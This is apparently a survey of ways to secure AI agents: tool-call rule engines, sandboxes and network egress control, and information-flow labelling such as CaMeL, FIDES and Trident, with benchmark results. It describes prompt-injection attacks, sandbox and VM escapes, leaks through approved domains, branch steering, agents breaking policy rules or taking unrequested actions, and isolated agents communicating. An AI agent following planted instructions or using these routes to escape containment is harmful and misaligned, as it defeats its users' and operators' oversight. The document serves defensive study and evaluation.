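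Rewording can make some of these enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who asks for "something for my trouble". The agent could also still bring up compensation in a message, because the rule controls only the tools. To enforce the order of the procedure, a developer could use one agent to collect the customer's details and another to arrange the trip, but that means redesigning the system for one requirement.

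### What happened when the checks were switched on

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without enforcement. Without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but let the calls proceed. In both conditions, the agents had the full policy in their prompts, and another language model played the user. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one violation when the checks were not enforced, and the share of tasks completed successfully in each condition. The p-value is the probability of a difference in success at least this large if enforcement had no effect.

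| Test | Model | Violations without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, 300 tasks, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, 300 tasks, generic web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

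The researchers also had a language model generate medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, and tested the agent on 50 of them, chosen at random. Without enforcement, violations rose to 62% with specific tools and 78% with generic web requests.

With enforcement the violation rate was zero everywhere, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them. A rule that misstated the policy would still have produced a rate of zero. CAR-bench's own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge, is better evidence, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with enforcement. The violation rates without enforcement may also be somewhat too high, because some checks needed an extra argument, such as the customer's ID, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply it.

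*NOMOS* is a stricter test because it scored violations against a separate encoding of the policy. A model had compiled the rules, and some violations got through. The share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. The airline agent also attempted fewer changes, 116 instead of 353.

Newer models also break rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in 13% to 15% of the tasks that threatened the policy, even with the policy in its prompt.

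### Do fixed rules make agents less useful?

Success rose in all five comparisons in the table, although Díaz and colleagues warn that fixed rules may block some legitimate work. Hong and colleagues suggest that a block stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the error message helps it find a permitted way to do the task. Reddy and colleagues found a larger effect on the same airline benchmark. With four rules, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in an unrepeated experiment.

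But three of the five differences in the table could easily be due to chance, and 50 airline tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss or gain. The medical result also depends on the baseline, since the guarded tools gained only three points over the benchmark's original generic tools.

Rules can also be expected to help on these benchmarks in particular. The airline benchmark judges a task by the final state of the database, so an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation fails, and a rule that blocks the cancellation can turn that failure into a success. Reddy and colleagues found no such benefit in a shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the drop was small enough to be chance, and much of it came from a bug in their rules.

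When rules cannot rescue a task in this way, they tend to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In Wang and colleagues' test of a household robot agent, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the policy engine in *Sapien* (2026), which keeps track of earlier steps, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The model that wrote the policies had no access to the environment in advance, so its policies sometimes relied on wrong assumptions about the data or left out a tool the agent needed.

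*NOMOS* recorded the largest drop in success on harmless tasks, from 57.1% to 14.3% on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. One compiled rule was faulty and never fired, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. Repairing the rule stopped all of these attacks but caused the drop, because the repaired rule blocked messages to anyone the user had not named, and many Slack tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading.

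The amount of legitimate work a rule blocks therefore depends largely on where the agent gets the targets of its actions. A customer of the airline identifies the booking and the database supplies the rest, so a rule can check a cancellation while blocking little legitimate work. An office assistant, however, often has to act on a name or address it has just read in a document. A rule that treats everything in documents as untrusted makes much of that work impossible.

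### How rule sets fail

The effect of a missing rule depends on the engine's default. Saboo and Dong's code allows anything that none of its rules catches, so a forgotten rule may go unnoticed until it causes harm. Progent and AWS's engine block anything that no rule allows, so someone soon complains if a permission is missing. But blocking by default does not help when an existing permission is too broad. The bank policy in *NOMOS* permits payments to known payees, and in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the user had paid before.

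Rules can also become outdated. The fixed "149.00" in Saboo and Dong's code is correct for only one order. *NOMOS* found that a prohibition never fires if it refers to an argument that the tool doesn't have, so a developer could disable one without any warning by renaming `recipient` to `payee`. *NOMOS* repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a set of rules, but it compares the rules' arguments with the tool's only when it first compiles the rules. It would be safer to repeat that comparison after every change to a tool.

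Legitimate exceptions are harder to prepare for because nobody has thought of them yet. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in that file, so the *NOMOS* rule blocks the payment, just as it would block an attacker's. The developer can have a person decide such cases, but has to put the exception in the right place. In AWS's engine, for instance, a new "permit" rule cannot override an existing "forbid", so the developer has to narrow the "forbid".

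When a model writes the rules, it adds its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules based on examples of risky behaviour. Some were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too rigid. The model was told to prevent unsafe pouring and banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. In *NOMOS*, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop had structural defects. One required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools for logging in. Comparing each rule with the list of tools is enough to find that kind of defect.

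Other defects appear only in use. One clause in a telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The *NOMOS* compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake when they replayed recorded conversations through the rules. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This kind of replay needs no new test cases or model calls.

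Saboo and Dong recommend running automated tests on the rules whenever a prompt or model changes. This is sensible, but tests often reflect their author's assumptions. The only valid refund in Saboo and Dong's four tests is for exactly $149, so the tests pass even though the rule blocks correct refunds of any other amount. Comparing the rules with correct solutions is a better test, and an audit of this kind exposed Reddy and colleagues' faulty baggage rule. Reddy and colleagues advise repeating the audit for each model. Their rules raised GPT-5.2's overall success, but on three tasks where the rules blocked calls, the model did worse than without them.

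## Limiting what an agent can reach with sandboxes and network rules

A policy engine can judge a refund because the refund tool takes an order number and an amount. But a coding agent's main tool takes any command a programmer could type, and it may be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Many developers respond with lists of banned commands, which work badly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. The testers could get around between 69% and 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

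Containment limits the files, processes, credentials and network destinations an agent's programs can reach, rather than the commands they can run. These limits apply whatever the task. Without them, an agent on a laptop can typically access everything its user can, as Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*. That often includes the whole file system, the network and any credentials in memory.

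### How the barriers work

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to a network, so the kernel is a natural place to enforce limits. An operating-system sandbox attaches rules to a program, and the kernel refuses requests that break them. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. A kernel flaw therefore affects every container at once, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in isolation. gVisor reduces this risk by adding a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests before they reach the real one. A virtual machine (VM) has its own complete kernel and runs on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates.

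Stronger isolation adds overhead, but the delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Small VMs start in a few hundred milliseconds but use more memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or at least 800 small VMs on one machine without trouble. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms accept the overhead because many customers share each machine, and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between them.

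Egress control usually relies on a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent's programs can connect only to the proxy, which checks each requested address against a list of approved destinations. Turning the network off would be safer, but coding agents need it to download packages and read documentation, as *Sandlock* (2026), a Linux sandbox, points out. File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a hijacked agent without network limits could send out any private key it can read, and that an agent without file limits could alter the system until it gained network access.

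An agent that can read a password can leak it or use it elsewhere, so the safest arrangement keeps credentials outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, for example, the agent sends code to GitHub through a proxy and identifies itself with a limited credential. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, attaches the real token and forwards the request. A compromised agent can't steal the token, but it can still misuse its access by pushing bad code to that branch. *Tracekit Box* gives the agent a meaningless placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to named hosts. If the key appears in a response, the proxy removes it.

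### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains three of its products. Its chat product runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine, and the first version of Claude Cowork used a VM on an office worker's desktop.

| | Temporary container | Operating-system sandbox | Desktop virtual machine |
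|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Separate files for each session, no access to the user's computer | Commands write only in the project folder, network off by default | Access only to the chosen folder and a settings folder, approved destinations only |
| Enforcing layer | gVisor and the network around it | The computer's own kernel, plus a proxy | The hypervisor, plus controls inside the VM |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace | The user must judge exceptions | The VM must start, and company security software can't inspect it |
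| Remaining damage | The session's files, or Anthropic's own systems if isolation fails | The project's files, and any readable data that can leave | Anything in the chosen folder |

The container runs none of its code on the user's machine, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's servers and keeping customers separate from one another. Other people had already tested gVisor for years, so Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the software it had built around gVisor.

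Claude Code can't work this way because developers want it to change their own projects. At launch it read files freely but asked the user before every write, command or network connection. Users soon tired of the questions and, according to Anthropic's data, approved roughly 93% of them. The sandbox lets most commands run without a question because the kernel blocks unapproved connections and writes outside the project. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, not how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether users give more thought to the few remaining prompts.

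The protection also depends on the settings. According to *Sandboxing*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, so a developer has to check that folders with passwords are on the denied list. If a command needs to reach a new network destination, Claude Code asks the user. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off this option and block unapproved destinations without asking the user. The sandbox covers only commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file-editing tools rely on the permission system instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the real desktop.

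OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly uses an operating-system sandbox and has network access off by default. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal settings, which allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can't override the settings that administrators impose.

Office workers need a different design because they can't be expected to judge commands. Anthropic's example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes temporary files. A developer can recognise this, but most office workers would have to guess. Anthropic concludes that an agent needs stronger isolation when its user is less able to oversee it. This rule is sound, but users who can oversee an agent don't always do so. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they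 also interrupt the agent more often.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent and all its tools ran inside the VM, and no program outside could grant an exception. But the whole product stopped working if the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the VM and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it. The company says the change had minimal security impact, but the VM boundary now covered less. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that reading files, fetching web pages and running local add-ons then depended on permission checks in the desktop application.

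### Assumptions that failed

The startup flaws mentioned earlier arose because Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings before showing the trust prompt, which was meant to stop the project from doing anything without consent. Rashidi describes a flaw at the same stage that could leak the user's Anthropic access keys. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user accepts the prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

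The leak from Cowork through Anthropic's own servers also showed that data can leak even when it goes to an approved destination. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as allowing every function behind it. Approving the company's servers, for example, had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. The token check that closed the leak runs inside the VM because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's by the time they reach Anthropic's servers.

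Other products have the same weakness. Docker's agent sandbox documentation, *Policies*, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to anything users have put there. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the name of the requested site and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this to reach other sites, and suggests that anyone who needs stronger protection use a proxy that inspects the contents of the traffic. Even such a proxy may not be enough. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers at the security startup AIR found a way to get data out of Vercel's sandbox through an approved server, which then contacted an unapproved one. Vercel had no fix ready in October 2026, and AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

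Anthropic's phishing exercise succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, which showed that an instruction from the user isn't always safe to follow. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, but a user who believes the instructions are genuine may also approve a new destination when Claude Code asks about it, so it is safer to block it automatically. The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise because staff shared it on the company's chat system, where some internal agents read messages. When staff realised this, they added a marker that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

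Anthropic's account also said that nothing on the user's computer was visible inside the Cowork VM apart from the chosen folder and a settings folder. Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that the VM was in fact connected to the Mac's whole file system, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports. Only user permissions inside the VM kept the agent from using that connection, and a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let the agent get past them and reach private keys and cloud credentials. Sharing only the chosen folder would have been safer, because even an agent with full control of the VM could then have reached no other files.

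Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Since October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run only in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Some organisations still run Cowork on their own desktops, and The Next Web says local users remain exposed unless they tighten their settings.

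This case complicates a lesson Anthropic drew in May. The company advised developers to be wary of custom parts, because its own additions had failed while mature components such as gVisor and hypervisors had stayed secure. Here, the file connection was a design choice, but the attack also needed a flaw in Linux, one of the most thoroughly tested programs. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used program for running containers, that let a container reach the host's files. Established components are still the better choice, as long as someone installs their security updates promptly.

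A sandbox can also fail even when the agent stays within its limits. Cursor, Codex and two Google coding tools could each write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. The security company Pillar found seven such problems, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products, while Google judged the two in its Antigravity tool hard to exploit and left them unpatched. A developer therefore needs to know which outside programs read the agent's files. The sandbox should block changes to any file that those programs treat as instructions, or a person should review such changes first.

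### What containment cannot judge

Sandboxes and network rules can't prevent harm from actions they allow. For example, an agent with write access to a folder of accounts can enter wrong figures in every spreadsheet. Cowork can connect a folder in a mode that forbids deletion, which protects against lost files but not against bad edits. A sandbox also permits actions the user didn't ask for, as long as they stay within its limits. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Judging whether the user wanted an action requires some understanding of the task, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for this.

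Connectors also weaken containment because they link the agent to services outside the sandbox, such as email or a company database. According to Anthropic, in Cowork's cloud sessions the servers make these calls and keep the access tokens out of the sandbox. The agent can't steal the token for a user's mailbox, but it can still ask the connector to send an email. With enough connectors, the sandbox covers only a small part of what the agent can affect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly argues that protection is incomplete once the agent can use helper tools outside the sandbox or unfiltered channels.

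Narrower permissions on each connector reduce risk. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also write to it. Read access still carries a risk, because the text an agent reads may contain planted instructions. For example, a GitHub connector may pass every security check and then load a project description that contains them.

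*Sandlock* suggests dividing a task into stages with different limits. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives that content. But one stage usually has to pass its result to the next, and a file-access limit or a list of approved sites can't determine whether that result is safe to use.

### What isolation costs the defenders

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. This software sees the Cowork VM as a single process and can't inspect what is inside, so the isolation that contains the agent also prevents the company's security team from monitoring it. The software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they run on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live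 monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies records of how their staff use its products, did not include Cowork activity, but Anthropic had added it by October.

When security software can still observe some of what an agent does, a company can combine the software's alerts with the agent's logs, as OpenAI does in its internal use of Codex. An alert shows only that something unusual happened on a computer. Codex's logs add the user's request, the tools the agent used, the approvals and any blocked connections. Another AI agent compares this information and reports to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or a real threat.

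Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Some software doesn't run in Claude Code's sandbox at all. For Docker, a common tool for building and running containers, the documentation suggests running the command outside the sandbox, but each such exception leaves another program with the user's full access.

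### Testing the boundary

A sandbox may not enforce the limits written in its configuration. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source version of Claude Code's sandbox. If the configuration listed no approved domains, the sandbox didn't properly enforce its network limits, so a developer who chose what looked like the strictest setting could end up with an open connection. Anthropic has since released a patch.

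In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The report found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An operator therefore has to test whether agents can reach each other and whether they can reach the internet.

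Published research does little to help developers choose between designs. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems on a shared benchmark. The products also keep changing. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor that an attacker could exploit during ordinary use.

Developers can run a basic test by starting a program inside the sandbox that tries to read a forbidden file, connect to an unapproved address and contact another session. They should repeat the test after each update, and also run it once on a machine that lacks the software the sandbox needs. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without one. Administrators can change that setting so that the commands don't run.

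## Tracking where data came from when an agent reads untrusted content

Fixed rules and sandboxes both work poorly when an agent has to act on a name or amount it has read in a stranger's document. Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, aims to keep a hard guarantee in such cases. It labels data by its origin and permitted readers, and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. It doesn't need to recognise a planted instruction, because the labels don't depend on the content of the text.

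Labelling data by its source is difficult when a language model processes it, because nobody can trace which parts of the input the model used. Everything the model writes after reading untrusted text must therefore be labelled untrusted, and soon the rules permit almost no action. To avoid this, designers have tried to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### How CaMeL sends a file to an address in a note

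Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, while a reading model processes untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL turns this division into a program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget to the address that Bob left in a meeting note. A plan modelled on their example would look like this:

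```
note    = read_file("meeting-note.txt")
address = ask_reading_model("Find Bob's email address in: " + note, EmailAddress)
budget  = read_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the note.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan, reads the note. It labels the text with its source and the people who may read it.
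3. The reading model receives the note and has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the note.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose an attacker has edited the note. An instruction to delete the user's files has no effect, because the plan contains no deletion and nothing in the note can add one. But the attacker can replace Bob's address with another, and separating the two models doesn't stop the agent from using it. CaMeL adds labels to prevent this. If the budget's label lists Bob and the finance team as readers, a policy can require every recipient to be on that list, which blocks the attacker's address.

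The same policy will block the legitimate request if Bob has a new address. The labels don't distinguish a colleague's new address from an attacker's, so someone has to decide whether to allow the request.

The full plan exists before the agent reads anything, so software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. The checker can reject a plan that would cut a computer off from the network without the security team's approval. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker may also reject some safe plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents.

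### How FIDES plans as it goes

CaMeL's plan can contain branches, but the planning model has to write them all before the agent reads anything. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. Its labels follow a simple rule. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

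label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ combines the restrictions of both labels. If either x or y is untrusted, so is z, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of the two.

When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a separate reading model process it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and from then on the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

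Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs a signal that there is or isn't a request, but it doesn't need the text of the emails. FIDES can restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker can influence only one bit, and a policy may allow that much risk. The reading model then puts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without seeing the contents.

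Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the suite that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. With no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, they counted none for FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which they discounted after reading the transcripts. They did not count actions that the policy allowed or attacks that only changed the wording of a message, so their zero means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker might still have achieved something.

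The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Label checks alone made the ordinary agent nearly useless for Slack tasks, and hiding data in variables made it somewhat more useful. FIDES did worse on travel because the policy allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, and because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

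### What the labels guarantee

If the labels and policies are correct and the planning model never reads untrusted text, that text can't add an action to the plan. Labelled data also can't flow directly to a reader its label excludes. Ordinary code enforces both limits, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording the text.

FIDES deliberately doesn't track indirect leaks. For example, if an agent sends a reminder only to patients with a certain diagnosis, the reminder reveals the diagnosis even if its text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues explain that tracking such leaks would mean blocking almost every outgoing action after the agent has read anything confidential.

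*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, a plan sets a variable `rich` to true, changes it to false if an account balance is low, and sends an email if `rich` is still true. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only in runs that change it. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label and the email goes out, which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak comes from the loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, and enough attempts can reveal an entire secret. An attacker who can't influence the plan would have trouble exploiting either leak, but a developer shouldn't treat CaMeL's labels as proof that a secret can't escape.

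The labels also don't prevent an allowed action from using a wrong value. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a planted instruction makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A policy can require that values as well as actions come from trusted sources, but then the agent can't send a summary of a stranger's email. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that no attacker caused, such as misunderstanding the user.

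The labels may be wrong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems trust whatever the user types. If an attacker persuades the user to paste a stranger's text into the request, the agent will treat that text as the user's own. The paper also notes that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data without a label, so if a developer forgets a label, the system trusts that data without any warning.

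The hardest request is to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, which the *NOMOS* rules couldn't handle either. The user has left the payment details to whoever wrote the file, and a legitimate account number has the same label as an attacker's.

### What the guarantee costs

The CaMeL paper reported a modest drop in task completion. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Later tests found greater drawbacks.

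Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. They also tested Randori, an agent they built in their own programming language, LLMbda. Many of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the table includes only those that did.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
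| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54% | 0 of 432 |

The policies blocked every attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Separating the two models had already stopped almost all of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. The policies are still needed because these attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the design would target the values in an allowed action, which separation does not protect.

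Randori's higher success rate depends on "endorsement", a statement in the plan that marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planning model first develops its plan in a simulation, where it can correct errors without seeing real data, and then runs the finished plan, including any endorsements, on the real accounts. Garby and colleagues proved, with the proof checker Lean, that changing secret data never changes what an outsider can observe, apart from whether the program finishes. Endorsement can't weaken this protection for secrets, but it removes the protection against untrusted values.

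Their design avoids much of CaMeL's loss partly by letting a model waive the check. The model writes these waivers, called endorsements, before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't ask for one. But the model can still endorse too much. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs with three models, and both exploited this on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but also can't pay the legitimate bill. The exact percentages are quite uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, but CaMeL's loss is too large to dismiss.

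Tracking where data came from takes more computation for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to such agents. A planning model that isn't shown the screen has to prepare a branch for anything that might appear, such as a login page. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planning model the full history again at every step.

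Foerster and colleagues report that the CaMeL version retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. The first-attempt figure matters more for tasks like booking a hotel, where a user can't make five attempts and keep the best.

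Some attacks still worked. Plans for web tasks usually include a branch for closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The reading model reported a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan and clicked, which took it to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model, but some versions of the attack got past both checks. They did not test policies on data, because a click alone doesn't show what effect it will have.

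Time is another cost. In its own tests on AgentDojo, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and defensive prompts.

### Counting approvals instead of failures

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based defenses. It counts a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent but lets the unprotected agent act freely. In practice, an unprotected agent would often ask a person before doing anything consequential, so the paper compares how many approvals each agent needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in the tasks it completed. When it asked only about actions that failed a label check, it needed 32. FIDES needed 19, and all three completed a similar share of tasks.

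Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account. Prudentia completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user overlooks it, the user approves that task too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that the user would catch every attack.

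Labels work best when the agent doesn't need to know what the untrusted text says. In a test on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, agents had to post a comment or upvote a post. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia never had to open the text, so none of the attacks worked and it needed no approvals.

### When the content decides the next step

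The agent can't plan other tasks until it has read something. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email, pay the invoice and handle any other requests. An attacker has added a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

The Trident system uses three models. A planning model has no access to the email, but it can send a reading model questions that have a fixed set of answers. A third model, also without access to the email, writes the rules for the task from the user's request and the company's policy. Here, the rules allow one payment, to the account in the company's own vendor records, so the changed bank details have no effect.

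Trident also limits how much the answers can influence the plan. A question with k possible answers costs log₂ k bits. Asking whether the email contains an invoice costs one bit, and asking which of three approved vendors sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Messages about whether a step succeeded use a separate budget. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, and everything outside the attacker's control stays the same, the attacker can produce at most

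2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. A machine-checked proof confirms this limit.

Trident's creators tested it on ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the agent's plan depends on the untrusted content. The table shows results under attack. When measuring the attack rates, the testers approved every request from the agent, as a careless user might.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Sonnet 4.5 |
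|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 20% | 59% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 10% | 9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 37% | 75% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54% | 64% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

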